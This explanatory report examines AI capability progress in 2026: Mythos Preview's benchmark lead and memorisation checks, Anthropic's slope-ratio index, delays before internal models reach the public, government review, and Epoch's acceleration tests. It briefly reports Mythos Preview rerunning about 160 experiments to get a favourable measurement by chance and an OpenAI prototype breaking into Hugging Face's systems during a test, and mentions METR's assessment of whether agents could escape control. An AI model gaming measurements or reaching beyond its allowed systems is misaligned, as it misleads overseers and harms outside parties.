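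A cut-off probability of 0.7 removed 8–15% of the tasks in each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That left about 21 of the 24 points on SWE-bench Pro and almost 10 of the 13 on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic found a substantial lead across the full range of cut-offs.

The same data also suggest that memorisation helped a little. As Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' scores fell because these tasks were harder for them, but Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some difficult tasks that the older models couldn't solve.

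This check works only if the judging model catches most of the memorised solutions. Those it misses stay in the filtered set and still look like ability. *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which an unreliable detector made gains that came entirely from memory look genuine. If all 24 points of the margin on SWE-bench Pro came from memorised tasks, the detector must have missed roughly three quarters of those tasks for the margin to shrink by only 3.5 points.

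The detector's estimates are open to doubt, however. Its median estimate of memorisation was higher for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%), according to *How good is Mythos?*, which took the figures from Anthropic's graph. Deng and colleagues had chosen the public Pro tasks from projects whose licences make them less likely to appear in training data, and OpenAI had found less contamination there. Either Mythos Preview had seen more of Pro than expected, or the estimates are unreliable. The graph also puts Mythos Preview's unfiltered score on Pro at about 84.8%, 7 points above the 77.8% in the results table.

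On SWE-bench Verified, memorization probably matters more, because Mythos Preview must have passed many of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model's 93.9% ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend, a far larger lead than on any other test it examined. Much of that lead is explained by the long plateau in scores before April, and the faulty tasks make it a poor measure of progress.

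Anthropic took different precautions with the other tests. For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Opus 4.6 then checked every transcript for answers the model had found on such sites, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. These steps stop a model from looking up answers, but they can't detect answers it learned in training, so they don't protect the score without tools.

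Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test on scientific charts, were in the training data. It rewrote 100 of the questions so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview did better on the rewritten questions than on the originals, which is strong evidence that it was reading the charts.

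Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, and left it out of the system card. Many of the images were in the training data, mostly from textbooks and homework sites, and few of the questions had an obvious variant of equal difficulty.

Anthropic did report results on BrowseComp, although some of the benchmark's answers have leaked online. Mythos Preview answered 24% of the questions correctly without tools or a chain of thought. It reached some of those answers through long deductions, so Anthropic considers 15%, the figure for short answers alone, a better upper limit on how much the model had memorised.

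The best evidence against memorisation comes from problems that the model can't have seen. The Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data. An outside partner also gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, while Opus 4.6 found two.

### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

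Anthropic measured overall progress with its own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it calls the AECI. Anthropic's internal data and the public data share few tests and models, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

Anthropic then asked whether its models had begun to improve faster. It plotted the AECI of each model that had set a company record against its release date, chose one of the models as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line before that point and another after it. The result is a single number:

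slope ratio = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line

A ratio of 1 means no change of pace, and 2 means scores rise twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

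The highest ratio is the least reliable. Its later line is based on two models released two months apart, so a 2-point error in either score changes the slope by 12 points a year. The lowest ratio spreads Mythos Preview's gain over more than four months, so it is less sensitive to such errors, but it still depends mainly on one model.

Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model seems to break the trend when it first appears. It concluded that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, though with large error bars, and said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

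Later releases could hardly lower the ratio, because it counts only models that set a company record. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so they left the ratio unchanged. On a reduced set of 11 tests, Anthropic measured 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

### Human research or AI?

If AI had caused the faster pace, progress could keep accelerating, with each model helping to build a better one sooner. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a critical threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

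Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people who made the advances behind the model. They said the AI models available at the time, which were much weaker, had not helped them significantly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the advances secret, although it gave external reviewers some additional detail.

The bend in the line also can't show how much Mythos Preview speeds up research, because whatever made the model better happened before it existed. The bend could only show the influence of earlier models.

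Anthropic also argues that a gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in the speed of progress. In an informal poll, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But new ideas also have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power as well as programming. Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would require productivity gains about ten times larger.

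That estimate depends heavily on how much progress comes from researchers and how much from computing power. Suppose the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If it takes a 40-fold gain in productivity to double the pace, the exponent is 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a factor of about 1.75 for the same fourfold gain. That implies an exponent of 0.40, in which case a productivity gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. The fourfold figure is also weak, because staff chose whether to take part and gave quick answers.

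Anthropic followed up on early claims from its staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. The model also made mistakes that a good researcher would avoid. After a task to speed up a program, for example, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a favorable measurement by chance.

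In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was probably right about the threshold, but he was less sure than he would have liked. Anthropic's rule is to investigate further if it detects an acceleration, and he pointed out that it had now detected one.

These reasons are consistent with each other, but they show only that AI was probably not the main cause. One possible cause is the model's size. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as the Mythos-class models that followed, and many observers believed it belonged to a new, larger tier. A larger model would raise scores once, and progress could then return to its earlier pace.

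### Eight months of progress in two?

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart. If Anthropic progressed 4.3 times as fast as before in that time, as the highest slope ratio suggests, those two months brought more than eight months of progress at the old pace.

The argument can be extended to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. The horizon had been doubling about every three months. At 4.3 times that pace, it would double about every three weeks, or almost three times in the two months. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would become 87 hours, more than two working weeks.

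This calculation assumes that the line through two points gives the true pace, that Anthropic's internal tests reflect general ability, that the announcement date is the right one to use, and that a faster rise in the index speeds up growth in the time horizon by the same factor.

The first of these assumptions does not fit Anthropic's own graph. A slope of 67.4 points a year would add 11 points in two months, but the graph shows a rise of only about 8, from roughly 153 to 161. At the earlier pace, a rise of 8 points would take six months, in which the time horizon would double twice, to 48 hours instead of 87.

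Anthropic's research tests do not show which figure is closer. Three of them have a threshold that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview passed that threshold on two.

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and found that it was 1.0 point above the old AECI trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Progress in the models Anthropic sold to the public had therefore not sped up. But Mythos Preview had almost no time to contribute to Opus 4.7, so this result is weak evidence about Mythos Preview's later effect on research.

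Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June, is a better test. If the pace of 67 points a year had continued, Mythos 5 would have scored almost 12 points more than Mythos Preview, a bigger gain than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Instead, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than," Mythos Preview in most cases.

| Test | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Change in points |
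|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 80.3% | +2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 95.5% | +1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 59.0% | +2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.4% | 85.0% | −0.4 |

These figures come from R&D World. Scores on some of the tests were already close to the maximum, but Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro still had room for larger gains. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic places the model's research abilities on the expected trend, so the April jump was probably a single large step rather than the start of progress four times as fast.

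### The same jump on the public index

Anthropic's graph includes only its own models, so it can't show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other companies' models. The public ECI includes those models, but Epoch AI has never scored Mythos Preview on it. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, the trend for the best public models stood at 162.0, so Fable 5 was only half a point, or about two weeks, ahead. When Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, the trend stood at 159.5. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, it was an estimated 3 points, or about two and a half months, ahead of the trend that day.

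This estimate shows why the jump looked so much larger from inside Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when it came out on 5 February, about 2 points below the trend. Mythos Preview scored 162.5, and a rise of 7.5 points takes more than six months at the usual pace. Almost two of those months made up for Anthropic's lag, two passed between the releases, and only the remaining two and a half put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend.

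On 7 April the best model the public could use was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, so by this estimate Mythos Preview was 4 points above the public state of the art. GPT-5.5 Pro cut the gap to less than 1 point on 23 April, well within the margin of error.

The estimate has several weak points, which could make it too high or too low. Fable 5 is a later model with a base somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, so its score may be too high for a model from April. Its safeguards may make the score too low, because they pass some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports that this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on a Terminal-Bench test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%.

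The 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone is also wide enough to put the lead anywhere from zero to more than five months. Epoch included GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 in the data it used to fit the trend. Both are above the line, so they probably raise it a little and make the lead look smaller.

*How good is Mythos?* reached similar results before Fable 5 existed, by feeding Mythos Preview's published scores into Epoch's formula.

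| Basis of the estimate | ECI | Months ahead of trend | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that Epoch uses | 160.4 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified, and a few more tests | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion of Anthropic's AECI score | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Fable 5's score, dated to 7 April | 162.5 | 2.5 | 0 to 5 |

These estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent results. The second depends most on SWE-bench Pro, and without that test it falls by 0.9 points, or about three weeks. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, one to two months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, and on trend on OSWorld.

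All four also compare a held-back model with models that went on sale. Developers usually finish a model before the public can use it, so dating Mythos Preview by its announcement and its rivals by their release gives it an advantage. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Counting from that date would put Mythos Preview almost four months ahead of the public trend, but a fair comparison would also need the dates when other developers began using their models internally, which are mostly unknown.

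The lead was larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. In May, *How good is Mythos?* had found a lead of less than one month, but some of the results available then came from an early version of the model. That version never completed the harder of two simulated computer networks at the UK's AI Security Institute, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April completed it in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a known weakness, so they are much weaker evidence of whether Mythos Preview was also better at finding new ones.

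## How far ahead are the models that laboratories hold back?

Every developer has a working model before the public can use it, and in the cases with known dates, the wait has ranged from three weeks to seven months. At the recent pace of progress, a wait of one to four months would put a developer's best internal model roughly 1 to 5 points above public models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

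### Eight models and when the public got them

Each delay in the table starts from the earliest date by which outsiders know the model was working. Its developer may have had it for longer.

| Model | Earliest known date | What happened then | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | OpenAI had finished training and began recruiting outside testers | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
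| o3 | December 2024 | OpenAI announced its scores | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | METR received a version to test | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | It reached gold-medal standard | No clear date | Probably months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff began using an early version | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
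| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | SecureBio began testing it for biological risks | 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | OpenAI announced ten mathematical results | Early September 2026 | 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | It began work on a famous open problem | Not known by early December 2026 | 11 weeks or more |

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to compile the dates of outside testing from system cards and evaluators' reports, and spot-checked the results.

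Some of these models changed before release. The released o3 scored slightly lower than the announced one, though perhaps only because it had fewer attempts at each question. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI therefore spent part of the four months finishing the model.

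The Olympiad model has no clear release date for a similar reason. The public may never have used the version that was tested. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI reasoning model earned a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few weeks later, but not this model. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, later promised a successor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

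Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available either, so the 15 weeks are the time until the public could use a later model of the same class.

The last model in the table became known on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offers a million dollars, by proving that the equations describing the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, OpenAI called the model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It started on the problem around 1 September, about two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, so OpenAI already had a better model when Astra became its best public one.

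On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was "working to responsibly release the model". It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but it is unclear whether this is that model or a version of it. If it is, the delay was 11 weeks; otherwise, the delay had passed three months by early December.

### Why developers wait

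Unfinished training accounts for part of the delay. Tworek said that the Olympiad model was still in development and that public releases now need a lot of polish. A model can excel at mathematics but follow instructions badly, and few customers would want such a model.

Safety testing was a major reason for the long wait before GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in August 2022, seven months before release. The outside tests that miclchen lists for later models were much shorter. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered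 appropriate for most such evaluations. Recent outside testing can therefore explain a delay of days or weeks, but not several months, though developers' own testing may take longer.

Cost matters most for large models, but the cost per problem is unlikely to be what keeps OpenAI's unnamed model from the public. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) describes as costly. However, the average result in the October manuscripts took only as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI already sells. Serving the model to millions of people could still require more chips than OpenAI can spare, or a smaller version that takes time to make.

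A developer may also gain more from using a model than from selling it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to give its competitors the same help. They cite an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and does not sell. The argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research. But a model kept inside the company brings in no revenue, and a rival may soon release a better one.

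Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, because of the risk of misuse. It first gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Eight months earlier, Delaney and Acharya had recommended using such a delay to let security firms find and repair weaknesses with a held-back model before attackers had an equally capable public one.

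Some of the models that laboratories hold back are never meant for release. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that should have stayed inside OpenAI. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as calling the model an "internal-only research prototype" that was never intended for the public. OpenAI has since deactivated it. Such a prototype can show what a laboratory is able to build without showing what its next product will do.

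Outsiders usually can't tell how much each reason contributed. A company that waits mainly for commercial reasons can still run safety tests in the meantime and cite them.

### The government's part in June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that contemplates a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government for review. The framework was to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Just Security, a website about national security law, notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and invokes no existing law that would permit it.

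On 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, so the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

How much the public lost depends on the test. GPT-5.5 Pro, which remained available, was less than 1 ECI point behind Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, however, the best score among the public models that R&D World lists fell from 80.0% to 69.2%, the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

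Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first give GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company did so under pressure from the administration, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), and objected to the procedure as a "long-term default". Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the system card for GPT-5.6 under 9 July, which suggests that the wider release came about two weeks later.

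Several observers concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime and treats the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in law. The two views are compatible, since a court can block a requirement only if somebody challenges it. OpenAI cooperated instead because it thought this was the best route to a wider release.

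The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This makes later delays harder to interpret, because a 30-day review adds a month if it begins when the developer's own tests end, but nothing if the two run at the same time.

### Six months or a few weeks?

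A common rule of thumb among people who follow the laboratories is that internal models are about six months ahead of released ones. The seven months between GPT-4's training and release support it, as does a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, so training came 2 to 5 months before release if Amodei meant the June 2024 version, or 6 to 9 months before if he meant the upgraded version from October.

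However, both examples count from when the model was trained, and the first usable version of a language model is usually much less capable than the released one. Later training can improve a model greatly, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Having a model that finished its basic training six months ago is therefore not the same as having a finished model that is six months ahead.

Others think that competition keeps the gap short. A record on the ECI has typically lasted about seven weeks, so a company with a finished model six months ahead could take the record at any time. It would lose customers and prestige by holding the model back. The waits of three to five weeks for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fit this view. So does the interest of OpenAI's own developers in Claude Code, Anthropic's public coding tool, which would be hard to explain if they had a much better tool of their own.

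This case also has weaknesses. The short waits are minimums, because they run only from when OpenAI showed the model to outsiders or announced a result. A company may have good reasons to give up the top position for a while, since an early release could be unsafe, reveal its methods or need too many chips.

The two sides disagree partly about what "ahead" means. OpenAI's Olympiad model was months ahead of the public models at writing proofs, but that did not make it a better assistant for everyday work. For models that developers intended to sell, the cases since 2024 with known dates suggest a lead of one to four months. A six-month lead is plausible for a single ability, or for a model that still needs a lot of work.

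### From delay to capability

If developers release each model after a fixed delay, the gap between the internal and the public frontier is

gap in ECI points = points gained per year × delay in years

The table compares the recent pace of 14 points a year with the earlier one of 6 and a hypothetical one of 28.

| Delay | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
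| 1 month | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 8.2 | 16.3 |

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months in 2022–23, which by this measure created a gap of 3.5 points. A three-month delay now creates the same gap. Developers have since shortened the delay before release, but faster progress has offset much of the effect.

If internal progress speeds up, outsiders notice only after the release delay. Suppose every developer waits three months before releasing a model, and the internal pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 January. By 1 April the gap has grown from 3.5 to 7 points, but the public trend still shows 14 points a year because every model released up to that day dates from before the change.

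The formula gives an average, but the actual gap changes abruptly when a new model arrives. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scores 147.1 and o1 scores 142.7. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 and announced o3 later the same week. If the announced o3 was as capable as the released version, OpenAI was then 4.4 points ahead of the public state of the art. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6, cut that lead to 2.4 points in March 2025, before OpenAI released o3.

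The same calculation for September 2026 requires a guess about how capable the unnamed mathematics model was. If it was about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had an internal lead of about four months on the day it released its new flagship.

A held-back model's lead over public models can also overstate its developer's lead over other laboratories, which may have unreleased models of their own. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, SecureBio had already been testing versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for five days, and GPT-5.5 Pro later came within a point of Mythos Preview's estimated score. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI that week was probably much smaller than the public scores suggested.

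### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because developers choose which results of an unreleased model to publish. In 2026, OpenAI announced mathematical results from unreleased models in February, May, August, September and October. Mathematics suits such announcements because anyone can check a proof without access to the model, but a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the model failed.

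OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted for the October manuscripts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. The August announcement was less informative because it described only successes, along with the cost of finding the ten solutions (about $2,000). Measuring a gap would still require a public model's result on the same 4,000 problems.

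Testing a model on a fixed set of problems from outsiders avoids some of this selection. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge. OpenAI still decided whether to take part and which model to use.

Another difficulty in interpreting the Navier–Stokes proof is that experts using other models were close to the same goal. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked in the same area for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, before OpenAI's effort began. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved such a problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it much more attractive to run 10,000 agents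 in search of one. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. The proof shows that OpenAI's internal model was very strong, but it gives no clean measure of that model's lead over the others.

The Institute for Advanced Study hosts a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies. The group has asked the companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and cost behind each result. Its main concern is that laboratories could get ahead of everyone else in the field, but publishing these details would also make the gap between private and public models easier to estimate.

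The known cases are a biased sample. Developers are more likely to publicise a held-back model when it does something spectacular, which makes the typical lead look larger than it is. They may also have strong models that they never mention, which would make the lead look smaller.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators have begun to get more access to laboratories' internal models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about the pace of progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses this access to judge whether AI agents could escape human control. It does not rank the companies, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR also let the companies redact private information and withdraw without public notice.

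Anthropic went further on 15 October with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The company can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require some redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators, each with an agreed scope (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

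On 5 November, METR published its first results from the closer access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The size of an internal lead is that kind of information. Readers can at least see that evidence is missing, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe how much they mattered.

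METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also examines Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Because the review is tied to a date rather than a product launch, a company can't postpone it by delaying a release.

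The same approach could measure the internal lead. On a fixed date, an evaluator would run a laboratory's best internal model and the best public models on the same private tests, in the same harness, and publish the difference. Publishing a rounded figure, such as "between three and six months", would reveal little about how the laboratory gained its lead. No agreement announced so far is known to require such a figure.

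## Has capability progress sped up since GPT-4?

On most measures, progress has been about twice as fast since developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. It is much less certain that the pace rose again in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by 5 points.

The main evidence is two straight lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 to record scores. One covers ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year. The other covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and rises by 14 points a year. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line.

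Reasoning models therefore brought a one-off gain and then a faster pace. If the record had continued on the older trend, it would have been about 144 in June 2026 instead of 162. The one-off gain accounts for about 5 points of the 18-point difference, and the faster pace for about 13.

### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a bend fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, so its good fit is poor evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test from April 2026, which compares curves by how well they predict later scores.

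The researchers used four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the data back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. The third was an index they built from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME contest. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

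| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Each kind of model has its own constant pace |
| Line with at most one bend | Chosen automatically | It changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
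| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by a growing amount each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the next six months. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until they reached the end of the data. They chose the curve with the smallest average error.

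They also repeated the test on data prepared in different ways. In one version, they joined successive records with straight lines, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). There, reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, so there was no sign of a speed-up.

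Several accelerating curves performed almost as well as the split. To find near-ties, the researchers dropped one data point at a time and checked whether a different curve then performed best. For any single measure, several curves passed this check, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show its exact form.

The choice of curve makes little difference to the description of past progress but a large difference to forecasts. If the record rises at a constant 14 points a year, it gains 28 points in two years. If the pace starts at 14 points a year and steadily increases by 5 each year, as on a quadratic curve, the record gains 38 points.

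The reasoning split also had an advantage that the test didn't remove, because people already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point when they chose to divide the data there. Predicting later scores fairly tests the slope of each line, but not the choice of where to divide the data.

### How slow was progress before reasoning models?

The slow pace depends heavily on one score, because GPT-4 is the only record from 2023 in the September fit. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Moving GPT-4 to the bottom of that range, with all other scores unchanged, raises the slope of the non-reasoning line from 6 to almost 9 points a year, and moving it to the top lowers the slope to less than 5. Without GPT-4, the line through the other nine models rises almost 11 points a year, not far below the reasoning models' 14.

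Leaving out GPT-4 goes too far, though, since it removes the first year of a two-year period. Older data also support a slow start. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, the record rose by about 5 points a year, from GPT-3.5's 118.6 in March 2022 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024. GPT-3.5's score is even less certain than GPT-4's, but it would have to be very wrong for the true pace to have been 14 points a year.

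Progress among non-reasoning models alone seems to have sped up in the middle of 2024. Their record score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 3 points a year), then by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5 (about 11 points a year). Long chains of thought can't explain the speedup, because none of these models was trained to write them.

Epoch's researchers acknowledge that the division into reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, spend more computation on each answer and train models to write out their reasoning. The additional reinforcement learning could have improved models that Epoch counts as non-reasoning.

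The date of the speed-up also depends on the method. In its earlier estimate, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the ECI record began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The date is probably this early because a trend that bends without a jump has to steepen before the first reasoning models to reach their high scores. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

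All these rates assume that the distances between models' index scores are accurate, which is harder to achieve than ranking the models correctly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality. It found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Excluding tests flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points. Zhu studied prices rather than the ECI, but estimates of how fast the ECI record rises depend on the distances between models in the same way.

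### Is the speed-up limited to mathematics and code?

The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch's researchers warn that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three measures also overlap, so they are not independent confirmations of a speed-up. FrontierMath, for example, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

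WeirdML V2 is a useful exception because it also involves programming. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, while developers have mostly trained their models to work in longer sessions with tools. If that difference explains the result, the speed-up depends on test conditions as well as on the subject. But the data cover only about a year of models before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change.

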